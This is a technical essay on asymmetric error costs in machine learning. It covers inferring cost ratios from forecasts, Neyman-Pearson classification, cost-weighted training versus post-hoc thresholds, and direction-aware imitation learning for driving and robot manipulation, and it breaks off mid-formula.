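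Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues (2022) describe in *DeeprETA* the asymmetric loss Uber uses to predict arrival times. Their model corrects the travel times from a route planner, and they consider arriving a minute late worse than arriving a minute early. They start from the Huber loss, which squares errors smaller than a limit δ and grows linearly beyond it, so that extreme trips have less influence. They multiply this loss by ω when the trip was shorter than predicted and by 1 − ω when it was longer. The ratio of the two weights is (1 − ω)/ω, so an ω of 0.2 would give a late arrival four times the weight of an equally early one.

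Hu and colleagues do not publish their ω, and unequal error costs are only one of their reasons for using an asymmetric loss. Travel times have a long tail, and the usual remedy, training on logarithms, sometimes produced extreme predictions. The paper presents the asymmetric loss as a solution to that problem too, so even someone who knew ω could not read it simply as Uber's view of how bad lateness is.

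Uber also uses the predictions for several purposes. Fares need an average travel time, so a deliberately long estimate would distort them, while for deliveries the worst errors matter more. Hu and colleagues evaluated the model only with symmetric measures of error. The model reduced the route planner's mean absolute error by 7.8%, but we cannot tell from that figure whether the asymmetry helped.

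### Inferring the ratio from past forecasts

If forecasters lean toward the cheaper error, their past errors should reveal how far. The economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann published a method for this in 2005, which *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) summarizes and extends. The simplest version assumes pinball loss, under which a rational forecaster predicts the a/(a + b) quantile. If π is the share of forecasts that exceed the outcome, the implied cost ratio is

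a/b = π / (1 − π)

Forecasts that exceed the outcome 80% of the time imply that the forecaster treats guessing too low as 4 times as bad as guessing too high. This estimate is rough when the record is short. With 50 forecasts, sampling error alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

The full method also tests whether the forecaster is rational. Someone who uses all the available information should overpredict 80% of the time whatever they knew beforehand, in booms and recessions alike. For every piece of information v that the forecaster had, this gives a condition:

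E[v × (1{Y ≤ ŷ} − π)] = 0

The term 1{Y ≤ ŷ} equals 1 if the outcome was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. There are usually more conditions than unknowns, so the method picks the π that comes closest to satisfying them all, and a statistical test (the J-test) checks how close it comes. Suppose a forecaster overpredicts 95% of the time after a good year and 65% after a bad one. No single cost ratio fits both rates, so with enough data the test rejects the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational under that type of loss.

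Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Once they allowed for unequal costs, they could rarely reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational. Their related paper, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), showed that even a small asymmetry distorts the standard tests, which assume symmetric loss. Those tests therefore have little power to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one with unequal costs. This supports Zellner's earlier argument that bias alone does not show irrationality.

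It doesn't show that the official forecasters were rational, though, because a more flexible loss can explain more forecasts. When Andrew Patton and Timmermann let the cost depend on the outcome as well as the error, the US Federal Reserve's output forecasts were fully consistent with rational behavior. Grolmusz (2023), in work with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, also reports a serious identification problem in the 2005 method, meaning that the data may not determine the asymmetry.

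The inferred ratio also depends on the assumed shape of the loss. If errors are normal and forecasts exceed the outcome 80% of the time, the ratio is 4 under pinball loss but about 8.5 under weighted squared error. A ratio inferred under one loss therefore should not be used in another.

### The dispute over earnings analysts

Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings are too high on average, and researchers have disagreed about why. In *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (2005), Basu and Markov argue that analysts probably minimize absolute error, which makes the median their best forecast. A few companies do far worse than expected, which pulls the mean below the median. A median forecast then looks too optimistic on average, even if the analyst considers forecasting too high and too low equally bad. When Basu and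 Markov replaced the usual squared-error regressions with ones based on absolute error, the evidence that analysts used information inefficiently almost disappeared.

Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2005), in *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?*, tested this explanation against linex loss. Under linex loss the margin grows with the variance of the errors, but they expected the bias of a median forecast to depend only on skewness. They used 79,653 quarterly forecasts covering 4,335 companies, and estimated each company's variance and skewness from its previous eight forecast errors. Forecasts were more optimistic where past errors had varied more. This remained true when the regression included skewness. The effect of skewness changed sign and was at best marginally significant. They concluded that predicting too low is worse for analysts than predicting too high.

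The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The measures of variance and skewness have a correlation of −0.87, which makes their effects hard to separate, and variance alone explains less than 3% of the variation in forecast errors. Forecasting the median can also produce a link between variance and forecast errors. If two companies' earnings distributions have the same skewed shape but one is twice as spread out, the gap between its mean and median is twice as large.

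The test also assumes that analysts are rational, but in the same regressions, past changes in earnings predicted their forecast errors. Analysts seem to have underreacted to news, which unequal costs of error do not explain.

Forecasts were too high in 37% of cases, too low in 51% and exactly right in the rest. Under pinball loss, this would suggest that predicting too high is slightly worse, whereas linex loss implies the opposite for the same forecasts. This evidence clearly shows an average bias but doesn't establish its cause.

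Even if analysts do have unequal costs of error, those costs may be wrong for anyone else. Clatworthy and colleagues cite research suggesting that optimistic analysts get better access to company managers and have better careers. Investors who rely on the forecasts do not share those benefits, so they should not adopt a cost ratio that reflects them.

In imitation learning, an expert's caution may already reflect a cost ratio. If a driver leaves more room than the car needs on 90% of stops, a policy that copies the driver accurately will do the same, even with a symmetric training loss. Adding a nine-to-one penalty would then count the same caution twice.

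To find out how cautious an expert already is, a designer needs to know what each situation required as well as what the expert did. It also helps to check whether an expert driver leaves more room on wet roads, as a driver who weighs the costs of error should. A constant margin could just be a habit. But as with the analysts, a margin that grows with uncertainty does not prove that costs are the reason. The driver's costs may also differ from everyone else's, so a driver who earns more by finishing more trips may brake later than the passengers would like.

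### Limiting the dangerous error instead

A designer who cannot justify any ratio may still know how many misses are tolerable. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a maximum rate α for the dangerous error and minimizes the other error within that limit. For a pedestrian detector:

minimize the false-alarm rate, subject to a miss rate of at most α

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this with cost-sensitive learning, which requires known costs and does not guarantee any particular error rate.

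Adjusting the detector's threshold until it misses 5% of the pedestrians in a sample does not reliably keep its true miss rate below 5%, because a sample is about as likely to make a classifier look too good as too bad. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation did not solve the problem.

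Their own algorithm keeps some of the dangerous cases out of training and uses them to set the threshold. Suppose the detector gives a higher score to objects that look more like pedestrians, and the designer has held back n pedestrians. Setting the threshold at the lowest of their n scores breaks the 5% limit only if none of them falls among the lowest-scoring 5% of all pedestrians. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches 59. With more pedestrians, the threshold can move up to the rth lowest score, which reduces false alarms. The chance of breaking a limit α is then at most the probability that fewer than r of the n pedestrians are in the bottom α:

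Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The guarantee works with any model that produces scores, but a strict limit requires many dangerous cases. At the same 95% confidence, a limit of one miss in 1,000 requires 2,995 dangerous cases, and one in 10,000 requires nearly 30,000.

Tong and colleagues also tried to predict the start of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 records of which only 60 preceded one. Holding back half of those 60 provides too few cases to guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. They suggest that a 20% limit on the miss rate might be reasonable for their best model if political scientists want a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%.

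The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the held-back ones and that the labels are correct. Mislabeled data make the standard algorithm too conservative, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026). If some cases labeled "pedestrian" are really low-scoring shadows, they lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

A limit on misses still implies a cost ratio. If meeting the limit means braking whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 2%, the car behaves as if a miss cost 49 times as much as a false alarm. The implied ratio also depends on how common pedestrians are. On a road with a tenth as many pedestrians, the same limit leads to about ten times as many false alarms for each pedestrian detected. A designer should therefore calculate the implied ratio and check that it is acceptable.

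### How much a wrong ratio matters

A rough ratio is often good enough. The table shows the expected cost when the designer assumes a different ratio in the braking example, where the standard deviation is 5 metres and the true cost ratio is 9 to 1.

| Assumed cost ratio | Margin | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (asymmetry ignored) | 0 m | 19.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 m | 10.8 |
| 9 (correct) | 6.4 m | 8.8 |
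| 27 | 9.0 m | 9.7 |
| 99 | 11.6 m | 11.8 |
| 999 | 15.5 m | 15.5 |

Assuming 99 to 1 raises the expected cost by about a third, while ignoring the asymmetry more than doubles it. Guessing three times too high also raises it less than guessing three times too low. The increase is especially large when the designer underestimates a large ratio. If the true ratio is 99 to 1 and the designer assumes 9 to 1, the expected cost is 30.1 instead of 13.3. When the evidence leaves a wide range, a designer should therefore lean toward the higher end, at least if outcomes are close to normally distributed.

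Yes-or-no decisions can be similarly insensitive to the exact cost ratio. Changing the ratio from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold for braking from 10% to 1%, which affects only the cases with probabilities in between. If the model is nearly always confident, few cases fall in that range.

This tolerance depends on the margin growing slowly with the ratio, but the margin grows quickly when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Suppose repairs take at least one hour, and the chance that one takes longer than x hours is x^(−1.5). The average is three hours, but a few repairs take days. Under pinball loss, the best prediction is 4.6 hours at a ratio of 9 and 21.5 hours at a ratio of 99. If the true ratio is 9, the expected loss is 10.9 for predicting 4.6 hours and 11.5 for ignoring the asymmetry and predicting the mean. Assuming a ratio of 99 and predicting 21.5 hours raises the expected loss to 22.9, so badly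 exaggerating the ratio is much worse here than ignoring the asymmetry. With even heavier tails, the average can be infinite, and then every prediction has an infinite expected loss.

Catastrophic harms pose a different problem, because nobody may know the ratio to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose shutting down a plant costs 1, and the accident it would prevent costs either 10,000 or 10 million. If the probability of an accident is one in 100,000, the expected cost of continuing is 0.1 in the first case and 100 in the second, so whether to shut down depends on which figure is correct. Few models can estimate such small probabilities reliably anyway. Limiting the miss rate instead does not help, because guaranteeing at most one miss in a million would take about three million recorded accidents.

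## Putting the costs into training or into the decision afterwards

A designer who has settled on a cost ratio can apply it during training or afterwards. In cost-weighted training, the designer multiplies the training loss on each error by its cost, so the model's outputs already favor the less costly error. Alternatively, the model can learn from an ordinary loss that ignores the costs, and a separate decision rule can apply them to the model's probabilities. For example, a pedestrian detector could learn from a loss that counts pedestrians 99 times as heavily as empty roads. Or it could learn ordinary probabilities, and the car's software could brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1%.

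A perfect learner would make the same decisions either way. Real models are imperfect, so training directly on the costs can give worse results even when the costs are correct.

### Why the choice makes no difference to a perfect learner

Let q be the true probability of a pedestrian, p the model's output and w the weight on pedestrians. The expected weighted cross-entropy is

−wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

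Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p). The loss is therefore lowest at

p_w = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

At 99 to 1, a model that minimizes this loss reports a true 5% risk as 84%. Weighted cross-entropy is not a proper loss, then, but the distortion follows a known formula and anyone who knows w can reverse it:

q = p_w / (p_w + w(1 − p_w))

| True risk | Reported risk at 99 to 1 |
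|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

The reported risk passes 50% when the true risk passes 1/(1 + w). At a cost ratio of 99 to 1 this is 1%, the threshold Elkan's rule gives. So the right threshold is 50% for the weighted model and 1% for the unweighted one. Using the 1% threshold on the weighted model counts the costs twice. The car would then brake at a true risk of about one in 9,800, as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm.

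With more than two options, each option y has its own weight, and its reported probability is w_y q_y divided by the sum of these products over all options. Suppose the true probabilities are 5% for braking, 25% for steering left and 70% for holding speed, and braking has a weight of 20 while the others have a weight of 1. The reported probabilities are then 51%, 13% and 36%. Dividing each by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 recovers the true probabilities.

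*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) extends both formulas to a table of payoffs for every combination of decision and true state. The probabilities can then be recovered only if the table, as a matrix, has an inverse. For example, if two true states have identical payoffs under every decision, no formula can recover their separate probabilities.

All of this assumes that training reaches the minimum of the weighted loss, which it may not. In principle, duplicating the rare examples in the training data has the same effect as weighting them. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares the two in models that combine many decision trees. Resampling clearly damaged calibration, but class weights barely changed it, although the formula predicts a large distortion from both. If the weights never shifted a model's outputs, applying the recovery formula would introduce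 an error. Anyone who inherits a weighted model should therefore check its recovered probabilities against observed frequencies.

Designers face the same choice with numerical predictions. They can build the costs into training by using pinball loss, or they can train a model to predict a whole distribution and apply the costs afterwards by choosing a quantile. If the cost ratio changes, designers have to retrain a model trained on pinball loss, because one quantile doesn't determine the others. For example, a 90% quantile of 46.4 metres could come from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 5, or from one with a mean of 45.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99% quantile is 51.6 metres in the first case and 47.4 in the second.

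Weighting afterwards avoids that retraining. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, note that this helps when the costs are unknown during training or change later. It also helps when the model is too expensive to retrain or belongs to another company that provides only the model's outputs. Weighting afterwards can also handle costs that differ from case to case, as they do for Elkan's bank.

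### Testing the two routes on images

Autor and colleagues tested what they call the "aligned learning premise" on two kinds of images. The premise, which seems natural, is that a model should do best on a goal if that goal is its training loss.

The first set of experiments used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, and trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of them. The second set fine-tuned an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Most of the experiments gave one class 99 times the weight of every other class. One further experiment weighted the X-ray classes by their rarity.

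For cost-weighted training, they put these weights into the cross-entropy. For weighting afterwards, they trained the same network with ordinary cross-entropy and converted its probabilities with the formula for p_w. They ran each version five times and scored both on the weighted loss, which cost-weighted training tries to minimize. They also scored the final decisions, crediting each correct answer with the weight of its true class. The table gives the averages.

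| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: costs in training | Weighted loss: costs afterwards | Decision score: costs in training | Decision score: costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal substance in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
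| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs to the decision after training gave a lower weighted loss than cost-weighted training in all seven comparisons. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with costs applied afterwards beat the best run of cost-weighted training.

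The decisions improved less. The score rose by 6% for pneumonia, by 0.1% for cats and not at all for cardiomegaly and infiltration. Smaller gains are to be expected, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves a case across the threshold. The pneumonia figure is uncertain. About 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, and if the share is similar in the test data, only about 55 test images do, so a few of them can noticeably change the score.

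For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted model without converting its outputs to account for costs. It had a worse loss and made worse decisions than either the cost-weighted model or the unweighted model with converted outputs. Training without costs is therefore a good idea only if the team applies them later, instead of simply picking the most probable class.

The experiments have several limits. For each run, the researchers reported results from the point in training that scored best on the test data, which makes the scores look better than they would in use. This probably doesn't explain which route did better, because they did it for both routes and the gap for pneumonia appeared at every epoch (pass through the training data) in every run. Nearly all the tests used a single cost ratio, and they covered only problems with many classes. In earlier work, three of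 the four researchers had found much smaller effects when the only question was whether a patient had pneumonia. The experiments also did not include sequential tasks such as driving.

### How heavy weights can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by separating two tasks that training combines, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to output given what was learned. The weights correct the choice of output but can weaken the learning. With weights of 99 to 1, a model can get a low loss by assigning a high probability of pneumonia to almost any image. Learning more about the image then lowers the loss very little.

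Suppose a model cannot yet distinguish two equally large groups of X-rays, one with a 10% risk of pneumonia and one with a 90% risk, so it assigns every image a 50% risk. Under ordinary cross-entropy, learning to separate the groups lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled so that they average 1, it lowers the loss from 0.056 to 0.039, a reduction about 21 times smaller. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because engineers would normally have to shrink each training step to compensate.

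Part of this reduction is appropriate. With a treatment threshold of 1%, patients in both groups need treatment, so separating them changes no decision. The weighted loss still rewards distinctions close to the threshold. If a group with a 1% risk consists of two halves with risks of 0.2% and 1.8%, separating them lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037. In principle, the weighted loss therefore directs learning to where it affects decisions. But a network learns through many small updates, and the visual features that separate 10% from 90% may be the ones it later needs to separate 0.2% from 1.8%. Autor and colleagues accept that cost-weighted training could provide the better incentive when the early stages of learning are very easy.

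Weighting may also have done worse because it makes training noisier. At 99 to 1, the roughly 190 pneumonia images in the training data carry almost a quarter of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which images they happen to be. In CIFAR-10, the cats carry 92% of the weight and the other nine classes share the remaining 8%. By a classical result in statistics, unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is equally large in all cases. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because, if it were right, the unweighted model should win even without conversion, and it did not. But the unconverted outputs estimate a different quantity, so they could lose on the weighted loss even if they were more precise. Noise therefore remains a possible explanation, and the reason weighting afterwards did better is less certain than the finding itself.

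### Weights that fade during training

With large networks, the weights may also stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from an unweighted one. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. The weights' effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

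The effect of the weights fades because a large network can remove nearly all the error on its training data. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% on every training image, the loss on each is about 0.0001. Multiplying that by 256 gives only 0.026, so even a heavily weighted image adds little to the loss. The network still makes errors on new images, but the training loss does not measure those.

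The explanation is more precise for simple linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, prolonged training on cross-entropy moves the model's boundary toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton tested whether something similar happens in realistic networks, which the proofs do not cover.

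Regularization, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely, can restore some of the effect of example weights. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, so the network can't push its training loss toward zero by making its outputs ever more extreme. Some loss remains on each example, and the example weights act on that loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not penalize large parameters and did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, restored some of it, though it was unclear why.

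This remedy is awkward for a designer who wants a particular cost ratio, because how cautious the model becomes now depends on the strength of the L2 penalty as well as on the weights. Byrd and Lipton point out that designers have no guidance on which strength produces the intended ratio.

A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), reached similar conclusions. Vo trained cat-and-dog classifiers with weights from 128:1 to 1:128, three times each. By about epoch 230, all of them classified half of the test images as dogs, the correct share. L2 regularization partly restored the effect of the weights, but dropout did not. When one animal was up to 16 times as common as the other in the training data, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2.

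Vo also tested a simpler model, logistic regression, on two crescent-shaped groups of points that no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still determined where the model's straight boundary lay, and therefore which points it misclassified. A small neural network trained on the same points separated them completely, and the weighting made no lasting difference.

If the weights lose their effect as training continues, one option is to stop early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and the common from the rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights that compensated for rarity, it had made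 balanced progress on all of these distinctions by step 70.

They then proved a version of this for a simplified model with squared error. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. With suitable weights, it never takes more than √2 times as long. For R = 10, the factor is 3.2 without weights and 1.13 with them. Weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, so the benefit is lost if training continues to the end. These weights corrected for rarity rather than cost, but cost weights enter the loss in the same way.

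With early stopping, the real cost ratio also depends on when training stops, much as it depends on the penalty's strength with L2 regularization. Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite an alternative from Kini and colleagues, who found that weights keep their effect in large networks if they adjust the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, instead of multiplying the loss.

Fading does not explain Autor and colleagues' results. Their weighted pneumonia models clearly did better on the weighted loss than the unweighted model without conversion, so the weights were still having an effect, and the best results came within the first ten epochs. A designer who trains with costs may therefore face weaker learning early on and weights that lose their effect later.

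Weighting afterwards is also difficult with networks that fit their training data closely, because they tend to be overconfident. A 1% threshold is useless if the model outputs 0.01% for cases whose true risk is 3%. Here, though, a designer can correct the problem after training, using data the model has not seen. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, one such correction removed 66% of the average calibration error and hardly affected how well the models ranked the cases.

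### When training with costs is better

The argument for applying the costs after training depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. A model too simple to represent the truth can give probabilities that are right on average but wrong near the decision threshold. In that case, training it directly for the decision may help.

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared two general procedures. The first fits a model of the outcomes by maximum likelihood (equivalent to minimizing −ln p), then chooses the decision that would be best if the model were true. The second, integrated training, chooses the model's parameters so that the resulting decisions have the lowest average cost on the training data. This goes further than weighting a loss because it scores the decisions directly.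 The researchers measured regret, the extra expected cost of a decision over the best possible one.

If the model class contains the true distribution and there are enough data, fitting the model first and applying the costs afterwards provably works better than integrated training, which includes the costs in the training objective. The probability that the regret exceeds any given level, suitably scaled for the amount of data, is no higher than with integrated training. If the model class does not contain the true distribution, integrated training works better.

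Pinball loss illustrates both results. Suppose a workshop has to predict how long repairs will take, and predicting too short a time is 99 times as bad as predicting too long. The best prediction is then the 99% quantile. If repair times follow a normal distribution, maximum likelihood estimates the mean and standard deviation from all the records and computes the quantile from those. Integrated training in effect estimates the value that 1% of the records exceed, so it depends mostly on a few long repairs. It needs nearly four times as many records as maximum likelihood to reach the same expected regret. If predicting too short a time is only 9 times as bad, it needs 1.6 times as many.

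Suppose the workshop still assumes a normal distribution, but repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, where most repairs are short and a few take much longer. Maximum likelihood gives a mean and standard deviation of one hour, which puts the 99% quantile at 3.3 hours. The true quantile is 4.6 hours. The workshop's predictions are therefore too short for 3.6% of repairs instead of 1%, and its expected cost is 29% above the minimum. More data won't fix this. Integrated training selects the normal distribution whose predictions have the lowest expected cost, so with enough data it predicts 4.6 hours, even though that distribution describes the repair times badly.

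Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, examined what happens when a model is only slightly wrong. This case matters because no model is exactly right, so the 2023 result could suggest that integrated training is always better. They divided the regret after n records into one part that never disappears, one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and one that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 1% and 1/n is 0.01%.

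The permanent part is never larger under integrated training than under fitting first, and the 1/√n part is zero. They call this a "universal double benefit". Fitting first can do better only in the 1/n part, and they prove that it does when the model is right or nearly right. Its main advantage then is a lower chance of very large regrets. Choosing integrated training therefore does little harm when the model is nearly right, while fitting first with a badly wrong model leaves a loss that more data cannot remove.

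These theorems are consistent with the experiments on X-rays because they assume that training finds nearly the best parameters for its loss and that there are many more records than parameters. A deep network with millions of parameters does not reliably meet either condition. It is also flexible enough that misspecification is less of a concern, at least if its inputs contain the relevant information. The case for integrated training is strongest for models with few parameters, such as a linear formula or a simple distribution.

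More recently, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, studied systems that choose a plan, such as a delivery route, from predicted costs, using decision rules that guard against errors in those predictions. They trained the predictor with the protective rule in place. Adding the protection after training means the predictor was trained for a different rule from the one eventually used. On transport and investment problems, training with the protective rule matched or beat adding it afterwards. The advantage was clearest with few samples, many simultaneous decisions and badly misspecified models. The resulting predictions were often less accurate even though the decisions were better.

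### Choosing a route

To choose between the two, a designer can check, in order, whether a later stage can apply the costs, whether the model's probabilities are good enough to use there, and how flexible the model is.

1. Find out whether anything stands between the model's output and the action. If a policy outputs a single steering angle and the car carries it out, no later stage can apply the costs. The designer then has to put them into training, as engineers do with penalty weights in robot policies, or change the model to output a distribution from which a separate rule selects the action.

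2. If there is a later stage, start with an unweighted model trained on a proper loss such as cross-entropy. Check its calibration on held-out data, especially near the threshold. For a threshold of 1%, this takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 cases with a stated risk of 1%, one would expect 100 dangerous ones, give or take 20, but among 1,000 the range is roughly 4 to 16, which is too wide to be of much use.

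3. If the probabilities are wrong, recalibrate them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and then applying the usual threshold gives the best decisions possible from the model's scores alone. The scores need not be probabilities to begin with. They also show how much miscalibration costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99 and the model reports 3% for cases whose true risk is 0.5%. Braking has an expected cost of 0.995 and driving on 0.495, so each of these cases wastes 0.5. If the model had reported 0.8% instead, it would still have been wrong, but the decision would have been right and the error would have cost nothing.

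4. Check whether cases with the same score really have the same risk. Suppose the model reports 2% for a group in which half the cases have no risk and half have a risk of 4%. It is perfectly calibrated, and the car brakes for all of them, half of them needlessly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error the grouping loss. Neither recalibration nor a different threshold can remove it, because both use only the score. The model needs better inputs or further training. They provide a way to estimate the harm, which tells a designer whether the extra training is worth its price.

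5. If the model is small or clearly too simple for the problem, train a second version with the costs included. Compare both on held-out data by the total cost of their decisions, each with its own correct threshold. Use separate data to decide when to stop training, so that the comparison doesn't favor whichever version had more chances to look good.

6. If a large network has to carry the costs in its training loss, measure the ratio it has actually learned. Take held-out cases where its output is close to 50% and count how many are truly dangerous. If the share is r, the model is behaving as if a miss cost (1 − r)/r times as much as a false alarm. With 99-to-1 weights, r should be about 1%. If it is 20%, the effective ratio is only 4 to 1, and the designer should stop training earlier, strengthen the L2 penalty or lower the threshold.

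## Imitating an expert when mistakes in one direction are dangerous

A policy that steers a car is harder to make cautious than a model that predicts a stopping distance, because it usually outputs a single action, with no probabilities for a designer to adjust afterwards. The aircraft networks in the next section are easier to adjust because they score every available action.

The dangerous direction can also change with the situation. A stopping distance that is too short is always worse than one that is too long, but steering too far left is dangerous when there is a wall on the left, and a few seconds later the wall may be on the right. A pinball loss that always penalized leftward errors more would make the car safer when the wall is on the left and more dangerous when it is on the right.

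Finally, a policy's errors affect what it meets next, so their true cost depends on whether the car can recover.

In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) criticize plain behavior cloning for its "lack of direction-specific penalties". They argue that an imperfect copy's errors should be less likely in unsafe directions.

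One option is a safety filter, which replaces the policy's chosen action with the nearest action certified as safe. This is the closest equivalent of weighting afterwards. But most filters need a model of how the car moves and its exact position and speed, which a car with only a camera does not have. If the policy is poor, the filter also intervenes constantly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) points out that the car can then end up far from its intended path. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the policy itself safer.

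### Weighting situations by how much an error matters

Plain cloning gives every recorded situation the same weight, so common behavior dominates. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show this by splitting the cloning loss into one term per behavior, each multiplied by that behavior's share of the data. If 95% of the records show a robot reaching for a goal and 5% show it avoiding an obstacle, the average error on avoidance counts one-nineteenth as much as the average error on reaching. Reweighting can help, but they find that the right weights depend on how hard each behavior is to learn and how accurately the robot needs to learn it, neither of which can be determined by counting records.

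Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate how accurate the policy needs to be in each situation. They call a state critical if a small error there can make the whole task fail. Let Q(s, a) measure how likely failure is after action a in state s, with higher values being worse, and let a_E be the expert's action. The criticality of the state is

C(s) = max Q(s, a_E + δ) − Q(s, a_E)

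The maximum is over all errors δ within a small fixed limit. To estimate it, the method freezes a cloned policy and trains an adversary, a second network that adds small errors to the policy's actions to make it fail. Another network learns Q from the outcomes. The method then scores every demonstrated state and trains a new policy with more weight on the critical ones.

When a robot stacks cubes, the score peaks just before the gripper closes on a cube and again as it lines the cube up for placement. A small misalignment at these moments can ruin the grasp, whereas the robot can usually recover from an error of the same size while it is still reaching for the cube.

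On four simulated tasks, the weights raised the average success rate from 48.5% to 61.5%. Cube stacking improved from 68% to 91%, but peg insertion did not improve (26% without the weights, 25% with them). Ciftci and colleagues found that the weights help only if the original policy makes its larger errors in critical states. One simpler guess about which states matter, giving more weight to those where the gripper was close to the object, cut the average success rate to 2%.

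In tests on a real robot arm, with 25 attempts per policy, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The cube-stacking difference is 14 successes against 19, which could easily be chance.

These weights capture how much the situation matters, but not the direction of the error. They multiply a symmetric loss, so the penalty for moving a gripper one centimetre too low is the same as for moving it one centimetre too high, even if only the first crushes the object. The adversary learns which direction does the most harm in each state, but the score records only the amount of harm. As with cost-weighted classifiers, the weights matter only while the policy still makes errors on its training data. The method also needs a robot that is allowed to fail, since training the adversary took 50 runs for stacking and 150 for the tape.

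### Learning from demonstrations that include risky behavior

Critical-state weights are useful only if the expert's actions are worth copying. Records of human driving include people who run red lights or follow other cars too closely, and a policy that copied them accurately would do the same. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with a few runs marked as risky and uses them to find similar behavior in a larger, unmarked collection. Marking a whole run is much easier than assigning a cost to each moment in it.

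The method learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each pair of situation and action. Training pushes the average cost of a group of marked runs above that of a group of unmarked runs. Comparing single runs would often be misleading, because an unmarked run can be as risky as a marked one. If a share α of the unmarked runs is safe, a group of K of them contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. When α is 10%, this probability is 10% for a single run and nearly 100% for a group of 128, the size used in the main experiments.

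The policy then learns by cloning, with each unmarked run weighted by

exp(−C/β)

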